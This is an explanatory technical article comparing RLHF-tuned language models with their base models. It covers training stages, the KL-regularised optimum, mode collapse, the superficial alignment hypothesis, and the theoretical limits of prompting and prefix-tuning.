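# How RLHF-tuned language models differ from their base models in what they output, and whether prompting removes the difference

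## Base models, tuned models and what it would mean for prompting to remove the difference

A base language model is a neural network trained to predict text, using a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. Companies seldom offer a base model to the public without first training it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, so that it works as an assistant. The result is called a tuned model, and ChatGPT runs on one. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A tuned model has the same architecture as its base model and starts from its weights, but the two respond differently to the same prompt. Researchers disagree about how deep that difference goes, and some hold that a good prompt can make the base model behave like an assistant without further training. Whether they are right depends a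 good deal on what counts as the same behaviour.

### Predicting text and answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more.

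These token probabilities fix a probability for every complete response. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* made of *N* tokens, the last of which marks the end,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_N \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{N-1}).$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.36. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as a distribution over all possible strings. The output distribution for a prompt is the full list of possible responses with their probabilities.

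*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?" A tuned model will typically open with a polite phrase, list sources such as solar, wind and hydroelectric with a sentence about each, and then stop. A base model continues the page on which the question might appear. The paper lists four things it tends to do: repeat the question, make up further questions ("Which of them is the cheapest?"), add context ("I need this for a school project"), or answer in a way people do not much like, for instance with a bare "Solar energy, wind energy." These are all plausible continuations, because questions on the web often appear in lists of questions or in forum posts.

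Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more requests like it. In course slides from the University of Washington, a base model asked for 2+2 answers "Four", adds that this becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and then moves on to a physics question in Chinese. The tuned model in the slides replies "2 + 2 equals 4." Lambert prompts a base model and its tuned version with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then John McCain. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush in a full sentence, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models give the right name, but they differ in what they write around it and where they stop.

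### The stages of tuning

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with the responses they want, and adjust the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much narrower set of texts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 training prompts and a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT.

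RLHF then uses comparisons between responses. In the InstructGPT project, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score. The SFT model then wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable. To keep the model from changing too much during this training, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, weighted by β, that grew as the model moved away from the SFT model. The penalty did not measure distance from GPT-3 itself.

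Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs of preferred and rejected responses but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. Lambert credits DPO with about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, which helps explain why it dominated open models in 2024. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. That reward doesn't use human preferences, so a finding about RLVR may not hold for RLHF.

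Most tuned models have been through several of these stages, so comparing a base model with its tuned version measures their combined effect. Lin and colleagues, for example, compare two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with three "aligned" counterparts. Llama-2-Chat had both SFT and RLHF, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only SFT. A result that holds for all three pairs is therefore hard to attribute to reinforcement learning.

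Studies that keep the intermediate models can separate the effects of the training stages. When Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to compare outputs, plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time, so prompting recovered part of the gain from training. The effect of each stage also depends on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. When the SFT examples came from just two teacher models, the variety of responses fell steeply during SFT. When they came from a broader set of sources, the sharpest fall came during DPO.

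### Ways of prompting a base model

The simplest way to get an answer from a base model is to use a template, with a few headings or markers that show where the question ends and the answer begins. The layout also helps the base model infer where to stop, whereas tuned models have usually learned a special token for the end of a turn. A prompt can add instructions, such as a description of a helpful and honest assistant, and examples of questions with good answers. Including examples is called in-context learning. The examples can be fixed or chosen for each question. Lin and colleagues tried both. They built an index of 800,000 instruction-response pairs from which to retrieve the closest matches, and they also wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt with a set of rules and three restyled examples.

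Prefilling supplies the opening of the answer. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an untuned Llama 2 model answered fluently when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The technique is effective partly because someone else has already chosen the first few words. Examples in the prompt can also give the base model outside help. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested some prompts whose sample answers came from the tuned model that the base model was supposed to imitate. All these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, and researchers call them in-context alignment.

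### Sampling settings and measures of distance

The text a user sees depends on both the model's output distribution and how the program picks tokens from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Otherwise the program draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them in two ways. Temperature, written *T*, raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches *p* and discards the rest.

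*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sampled responses for its comparisons at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The temperature changes these to about 69%, 26% and 5%. Top-p then removes the third token, which the model would produce one time in ten without these settings, and leaves the other two at about 73% and 27%. Two models compared at different settings can therefore seem more or less different than they are.

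The usual measure of the distance between two distributions *p* and *q* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

In words: draw responses from *p*, and average the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under *p* than under *q*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it depends on the direction. It becomes very large when *p* often produces responses that *q* almost never does, and infinite if *q* rules one of them out, as top-p sampling can. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

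$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The sum in the KL formula runs over every possible string, so researchers estimate it from samples and average over a set of prompts. They can also measure it one token at a time. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the divergence between whole strings equals the sum of the next-token divergences after every possible beginning, each weighted by the beginning's probability under *p*. A small average divergence of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token response, which makes a typical response about twenty times more likely under one model than under the other.

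### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that tuning adds little is older than its name. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published with the release of InstructGPT, suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The same passage described these abilities as "difficult to elicit through prompt engineering alone".

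Zhou and colleagues turned the idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. To test this, they trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 selected prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003 in 65%.

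That is good evidence that a small amount of SFT has a large effect. It is weaker evidence about prompting, because the experiment changed the weights. Zhou and colleagues also compared only one response per prompt, so their results cannot show how responses to the same prompt vary.

The hypothesis is also hard to state precisely. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions. Supporters have cited small training sets, small changes to the weights and well-designed prompts as if these were one kind of evidence, while critics have replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with extensive further tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring how long a program must be to reach a given score on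 a task when it has access to the pretrained weights. On their reading, the hypothesis claims that this access makes short programs, such as prompts, sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. They found 151-kilobyte programs that performed strongly on some tasks. But reaching a pretrained model's best performance could take programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced that length by several orders of magnitude.

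This version is clearer, but it concerns scores. Taken literally, the original word "subdistribution" implies something stronger. The tuned model's responses would be a portion of the base model's, and a prompt selecting the right portion would reproduce them in the right proportions.

### Three meanings of success

The claim that a prompted base model behaves like its tuned counterpart can mean any of three things. The weakest is *equal quality*, meaning that judges give the two models' answers the same scores on average. Another is *resembling samples*, where at least some of the base model's responses are close to what the tuned model would produce. The strictest is *equal distribution*, where every possible response is as likely from one model as from the other. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistical test of equal distribution to check whether a commercial service is running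 the model it advertises. It draws prompts and completions from two sources at the same sampling settings and tests whether they come from the same distribution. A finite sample can disprove equality but not prove it, so in practice the question is how far apart the models are.

An invented example shows how the standards come apart. A user asks for a name for a kitten, and the two models respond with these probabilities:

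| Name | Tuned model | Prompted base model |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 85% | 25% |
| Milo | 5% | 25% |
| Cleo | 5% | 25% |
| Oscar | 5% | 25% |

All four are good names, so a judge gives both models full marks. The tuned model sometimes produces each of the base model's names, and five draws from the base model have about a three in four chance of including Luna, the tuned model's most common name. But the distributions are far apart. Two draws from the tuned model agree 73% of the time, against 25% for the base model. The KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model is about 0.80 nats, and the JS divergence is about 0.20. A user would hardly notice the difference when asking for one name, but would notice it when asking for names for a hundred kittens.

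If the two models have the same output distribution, the other two results follow, but neither of those implies the other. A base model might write excellent answers in a style the tuned model never uses, or it might match the tuned model once in five tries and write very poor answers the other four times.

Real models show a similar separation. Lake and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version 434 short questions on controversial topics, and GPT-4 scored the helpfulness of the responses out of 5. The URIAL prompt raised the base model's score from 2.21 to 4.00, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. It raised the average word overlap between five responses to the same question from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model. The prompt therefore closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness but about a third of the gap in repetitiveness. On a second set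 of 50 open-ended questions, it closed 68% of the helpfulness gap and 57% of the repetitiveness gap.

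## What the training objective predicts about the tuned distribution

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF maximises an explicit objective, and a few lines of algebra give a formula for the output distribution that would maximise it. The formula expresses the probability of each response after perfect training in terms of its probability beforehand, its reward and β, the weight on the KL penalty. Some researchers conclude from it that the penalty preserves the variety of the starting model, and others that the objective is bound to destroy it.

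### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives a response *y*, $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model in training gives it, and $r(y)$ its reward. The objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best π, write out the KL divergence and gather everything under one sum:

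$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

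The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and recommends viewing training as an attempt to match a target distribution. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls the target a "reward-tilted reference", which is the starting model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

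The total *Z* cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves a simple rule for their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the better one earns a reward of 0.1 and the other nothing. At β = 0.1 the odds change by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, so the answers appear 73% and 27% of the time. At β = 0.02 the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the split is about 99.3% to 0.7%. The value of the objective for different splits shows why:

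| Share of the better answer | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 73% | **0.0620** | 0.0709 |
| 99.3% | 0.0340 | **0.0863** |
| 100% | 0.0307 | 0.0861 |

At β = 0.1, a model that always gives the better answer scores lower on the objective than the starting model, because the penalty exceeds the gain in reward. At β = 0.02 the penalty hardly matters. Narrowing a distribution generally adds a fairly small penalty. A model that keeps only 1% of the starting model's responses, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.02 the penalty for that is 0.09 in units of reward.

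The optimum depends on the rewards and β only through their ratio. Doubling every reward and β leaves it unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the reader knows the scale of the rewards.

### What follows from the formula

The formula multiplies probabilities, so a response with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterwards. This excludes very little in principle, since language models give almost any string at least a tiny probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same fact to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a distribution on one or a few kinds of response. Every response does keep some probability at the optimum, but this is a very weak guarantee, because that probability can be too small for the response ever to appear in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to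 Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers β = 0.001, which it describes as a common choice. With that value, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely before tuning makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times likelier than the other.

Magnifying small reward gaps matters in RLHF because reward models learn from people who disagree. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward gap of *g* between two responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one with odds of $e^g$ to one. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the odds are 1.5, and the optimum raises them to the power 1/β. If the base model is equally likely to give either response, the tuned model gives A 98% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, even a 51% majority gets its preferred response 88% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities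 and Alignment* (2025) derives this power law and concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference". *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), whose experiments train models toward one side of value questions, likewise warns that a slight majority among annotators can become a strong preference in the model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the effect preference collapse and proposes replacing the KL penalty with a term based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. At the optimum of that objective, a 60% preference for response A produces A 60% of the time.

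Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Such ties are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. Dymetman gives an example with five answers, which the starting model produces with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. Only the first three are correct. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for those three and zero for the others. This limit is the starting model conditioned on the answer being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It fits the literal reading of "subdistribution" in the superficial alignment hypothesis. Graded rewards, such as those from a preference model, also change the proportions among acceptable answers.

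When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β decides which matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two groups of answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the starting model is about 6.7 times as likely to give the lower-reward answer. The optimum still favours that answer when β is above 0.132, and favours the higher-reward answer when β is below 0.132. The starting model's probabilities can therefore outweigh human preferences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this undermines the usual derivation of DPO, which fits the same optimum directly to preference pairs. In their view, the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in each pair the higher probability. The formula for the optimum holds without that condition, so their result is better read as showing that a DPO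 model can improve on its reference model and still favour the response people like less.

### The optimum as Bayesian conditioning

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to give a posterior distribution. The formula for π\* has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and π\* as the posterior.

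Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would find a response inoffensive. At β = 1, the factor $e^r$ equals that probability, so the optimum is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the reader finding the response inoffensive. Tuning then triples the probability of a response with a 90% chance of being found inoffensive, relative to one with a 30% chance. At β = 0.5 the relative increase is ninefold, which is equivalent to conditioning on two independent readers both finding the response inoffensive, and β = 0.1 is equivalent to conditioning on ten. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same range, from a modest update when the penalty is strong to an update that treats the evidence as "absolute truth" when the penalty is weak.

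The identity predates RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to work on control as inference and notes that the same proof justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. One can also reach the target without training, by drawing responses from the starting model and keeping each with a probability that depends on its reward. Korbak and colleagues describe such filtering and reinforcement learning as two methods of approximating the same posterior. In their account, tuning can therefore fail because the developer chose a bad target or because the method does not reach it.

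Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and variety of the original model. An objective with reward alone has a degenerate optimum. If one response scores highest, the best model always gives it, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum spreads its probability over many responses. The Bayesian reading does not guarantee that this spread is wide, because strong evidence, such as the agreement of ten readers, can leave a very narrow posterior.

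Conditioning here also differs from prompting, because the evidence is a score for the finished response, whereas a prompt is text that comes before it. The equivalence therefore does not show that some prompt would have the same effect on the starting model.

### A target with a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the optimum under common training settings is a narrow distribution. They find that it often does not give all high-reward responses a high probability. If rewards vary and β is small, the response with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. If two responses have equal rewards but very different starting probabilities, the one that started out rarer stays much rarer. Even a perfect training algorithm with unlimited computing power would produce these results.

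Another explanation for the loss of variety is the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the target, which penalises the model fairly little for missing some of the target's responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety in reasoning models to this weak penalty, which they say reinforces the first successful solution that training finds. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that the direction matters mainly when the model is too simple to fit the target. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit two peaks, so it has to settle on one or straddle both, but a flexible model can fit both whichever direction one minimises. They also derive the optimum for a penalty in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the tuned one. The formula is different,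 but equally rewarded answers again keep the ratio they had in the starting model.

One of their own experiments, a small case of RLVR, suggests that training can narrow the distribution beyond its target. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward ended with the model giving only one answer. In most of them the answer was 1, which was already more likely under the starting model. The formula predicts that 1 would stay more likely than 2, in the same ratio as before training. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the formula does not predict that 2 would disappear, and it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2.

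To correct this, the researchers gave acceptable but unlikely answers just enough extra reward to cancel the starting imbalance. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. They also tried a learned reward model on open-ended prompts, which is closer to RLHF. There, ordinary training barely changed the average number of distinct answers, from 4.01 to 3.96 or 3.88 depending on the algorithm. With the altered reward, the average was 4.14 or 4.62. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only 4.62 differs much from the starting value.

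### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how probabilities move during training when the objective is reward alone. They consider a simplified model that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Call the reward of outcome *i* minus the current average its advantage, $a_i$. They prove that

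$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j.$$

Training weights each outcome's advantage by its current probability. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains probability faster, so the gap between them widens.

If a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong answer 20%, the average reward is 0.8. Both correct answers then have an advantage of 0.2, and the rate of change is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 in favour of the first. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the equation gives about 78% for the first answer and 21% for the second. The KL-regularised optimum with the same 1% error rate would keep the ratio at five to three, giving about 62% and 37%. The drift slows as errors disappear, because the advantages shrink toward zero. If all outcomes earn the same reward from the start, there is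 no drift.

This fits the runs with 1 and 2 better than the target does. Badly formatted answers received no reward, so both numbers had a positive advantage early in training, and either could have gotten ahead by chance in the first samples. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs, so that training no longer favors an outcome for being common. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm settled on one, while the corrected version found all four.

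One paper calls collapse inevitable when the objective is expected reward, but acknowledges that a KL penalty opposes the drift. The penalty changes the conclusion, because for any positive penalty coefficient β the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between answers with equal reward. A model trained for long enough with exact gradients would return to that ratio, but real training usually ends well before then.

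### Where real training departs from the formula

A neural network cannot represent every distribution, so the tuned model may only approximate π\*. Dymetman shows why this matters when β is small. In the example with five answers, one imperfect model is correct 93% of the time and nearly preserves the starting model's proportions among correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives one particular answer in 88% of its responses. For small enough β, the second model scores higher on the objective because the extra five points of accuracy outweigh the lost variety. Lowering β moves the theoretical target closer to the filtered model but pushes the achievable result toward a few repeated answers.

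Stopping early has the opposite effect, since it leaves the model closer to where it began. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. In that case, we can't infer much about the final distribution from β, and the enormous ratios predicted for β = 0.001 may never arise. The algorithm can also change the objective. GRPO, a common method for RLVR, scores each response against a group of others for the same prompt and rescales the scores. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this rescaling alters the quantity that training maximises, so the formula for π\* does not apply exactly to GRPO.

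The reward can also be wrong, and the formula magnifies its errors just as it magnifies real differences in quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in reward models to accidental patterns in their training data and concludes that standard RLHF can amplify them. More data would not remove every such bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour responses that are already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have this bias. If the reward includes a term α log $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, even if the two are equally good.

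The formula also compares the tuned model with the model at the start of reinforcement learning, which is often not the base model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the pretrained model as the typical reference, but Yang and colleagues describe the SFT model as typical, and InstructGPT used its SFT model. When the SFT model is the reference, the reference includes the changes made during SFT. If SFT reduces one phrasing from 20% of responses to 0.1%, the KL penalty will keep it near 0.1% unless it earns a higher reward than the alternatives. SFT does not use a reward, so how much it narrows the distribution depends largely on how varied its training responses are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

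Some recent recipes omit the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the final stage of training for Olmo 3 Think was RLVR with no KL penalty. With β = 0, the formula no longer specifies a single target distribution. Dymetman points out that every distribution over correct answers then earns the same maximum reward, including one that always gives the same answer. The result of training depends on the starting model, the random samples and the length of the run, and nothing opposes the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. Even so, outputs do not always narrow severely. Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept about 93% of the base model's semantic diversity.

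## What a prompt can do in principle

At its theoretical optimum, RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward. A prompt also changes these probabilities, without any training. Let *p* be the base model, *x* a question and *s* a prompt that comes before it. If reinforcement learning began from the base model and reached its optimum, the prompt would have exactly the same effect as the training if

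$$\log \frac{p(y \mid s, x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

for every question *x* and response *y*. The left side is the change that the prompt makes to the log-probability of a response, and the right side is the change that training makes. The difficulty is that the same *s* has to work for every question, while training can learn a different adjustment for each.

### The size of the shift

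Suppose that 0.1% of a base model's responses to a question are direct answers that stop at the right point, and that the figure for the tuned model is 90%. The odds of a direct answer go from 1:999 to 9:1. That is a factor of 8,991, or a shift of about 9.1 nats in the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 2.2 + 6.9 = 9.1.$$

Reinforcement learning produces this shift if direct answers earn 0.91 more reward than all other responses at β = 0.1, or 0.18 more at β = 0.02.

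A prompt can supply that much quite easily if the same choice suits every question. Imagine a predictor that treats each document as coming from one of many sources, such as forum threads, exam papers and pages of answered questions. It starts by giving the pages of answered questions a probability of 0.1%. If each token of the prompt is twice as likely under that source as under the others, 13 tokens multiply the odds by 8,192 and raise the source's probability to 89%. The predictor will then probably give a direct answer to whatever question comes next.

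Reproducing a tuned model's preferences with a prompt is much harder if they depend on the question. A tuned model might nearly always name kittens Luna and tell one particular joke about coffee. A prompt that promotes direct answers will not produce either preference, so a prompt would have to supply a separate 9.1 nats of evidence for the name, for the joke and for every similar case. By Bayes' rule, no prompt can multiply the probability of a source by more than 1/*p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the prompt itself. Going from 0.1% to 90% is a factor of 900, so the prompt must carry at least log₂ 900, or about 10 bits, of information. A thousand unrelated preferences of this strength would need about 10,000 bits.

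### Selecting from the training data

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) analyses when prompting a predictor can make it match a target distribution. The paper defines a task as a probability distribution over sequences. A network that learns to predict sequences from many unlabelled tasks approaches an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weights each task by how well it explains the text so far. A prompt shifts those weights. If the target is a single task that occurred in pretraining, a long enough prompt can put nearly all the weight on it, so that the predictor's probabilities almost equal the target's.

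The guarantee fails when the target is a mixture of tasks or requires new behaviour. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with small networks trained on sequences of flips from coins whose chance of heads varied uniformly between 0 and 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A prompt with 19 heads in 98 flips works well for imitating a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six flips are too few, because one head gives a prediction of 25% and no heads gives 12.5%.

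The second target was a mixture, in which half the sequences came from a coin with a 20% chance of heads and half from a coin with an 80% chance. A long prompt of mostly tails makes the predictor behave like the first coin, one of mostly heads makes it behave like the second, and a balanced one makes it expect a fair coin. None of these prompts makes it behave like one coin in half its sequences and like the other in the rest. Soft prompts replace tokens with vectors that training can set to any value. A soft prompt of six vectors matched the single coin. Soft prompts could not match the mixture, but changing the weights could.

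A language model that gives a short answer 30% of the time and a long list 70% of the time might be a mixture of this sort. But if the training text contains a source that varies in the same way, this behavior would count as a single task. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would be new to a large model, because nobody knows its pretraining distribution explicitly.

### What a prefix changes inside a transformer

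Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention. At each position, an attention head scores the tokens so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyzes how this average changes when a prefix comes before the user's text. The analysis covers ordinary prompts, soft prompts and prefix-tuning, which trains separate prefix vectors for every layer. Prefix-tuning is the most powerful of the three, so its limits apply to the other two.

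The prefix takes some share α of the weight. It does not change the scores between tokens of the user's text, so their weights all shrink by the same factor, 1 − α. If a token gave one word 40% of its attention and another 20%, and the prefix takes half the total, the figures become 20% and 10%. The ratio is still two to one. The head's output changes from *t* to

$$t' = (1 - \alpha)\, t + \alpha\, v.$$

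With a one-token prefix, *v* is the same vector whatever the user writes, so the prefix can only pull the output in a fixed direction. Longer prefixes offer more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly used them. Training the weights can change the scores themselves. In the formula, a stronger pull from the prefix also leaves less of the original output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor performance of prefix-tuning on modern language models to a trade-off of this kind.

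The result assumes that the prompt precedes the user's text. It is exact only if the head receives the same inputs with and without the prefix, which in a full model is true of the first layer. Later layers receive inputs that the prefix has already altered, so their attention can change. In a simplified two-layer model, Petrov and colleagues show that the prefix adds terms to the attention score between two tokens, each of which depends on the content of only one of them. The prefix only rescales the term that depends on both tokens, whereas training the weights can change that term freely. The result therefore doesn't rule out that prompts can redirect attention in a model with dozens of layers, but they have less freedom to do so than training has.

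Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Further training of all its weights on descending order gave 85% accuracy on the new task, while training only a prefix gave 0%. They then trained a model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) with nothing in the input to show which applied. Without a prefix, the model did each task about a quarter of the time. A prefix of length one raised the chosen task to between 90% and 98%, a shift of roughly 3 to 5 nats in log-odds.

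Prefixes could also combine skills a model had already learned. In a deeper model, a prefix produced an ascending list with one added to each number 93% of the time. But a prefix reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights, reached 92% on the counting task in a four-layer model. It used the same number of trainable values as a prefix that scored 0%, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters. Petrov and colleagues stress that these are toy models. Still, a base model's training data includes a great many answered questions, so behaving like an assistant is probably closer to choosing among tasks it has already learned than to learning to count.

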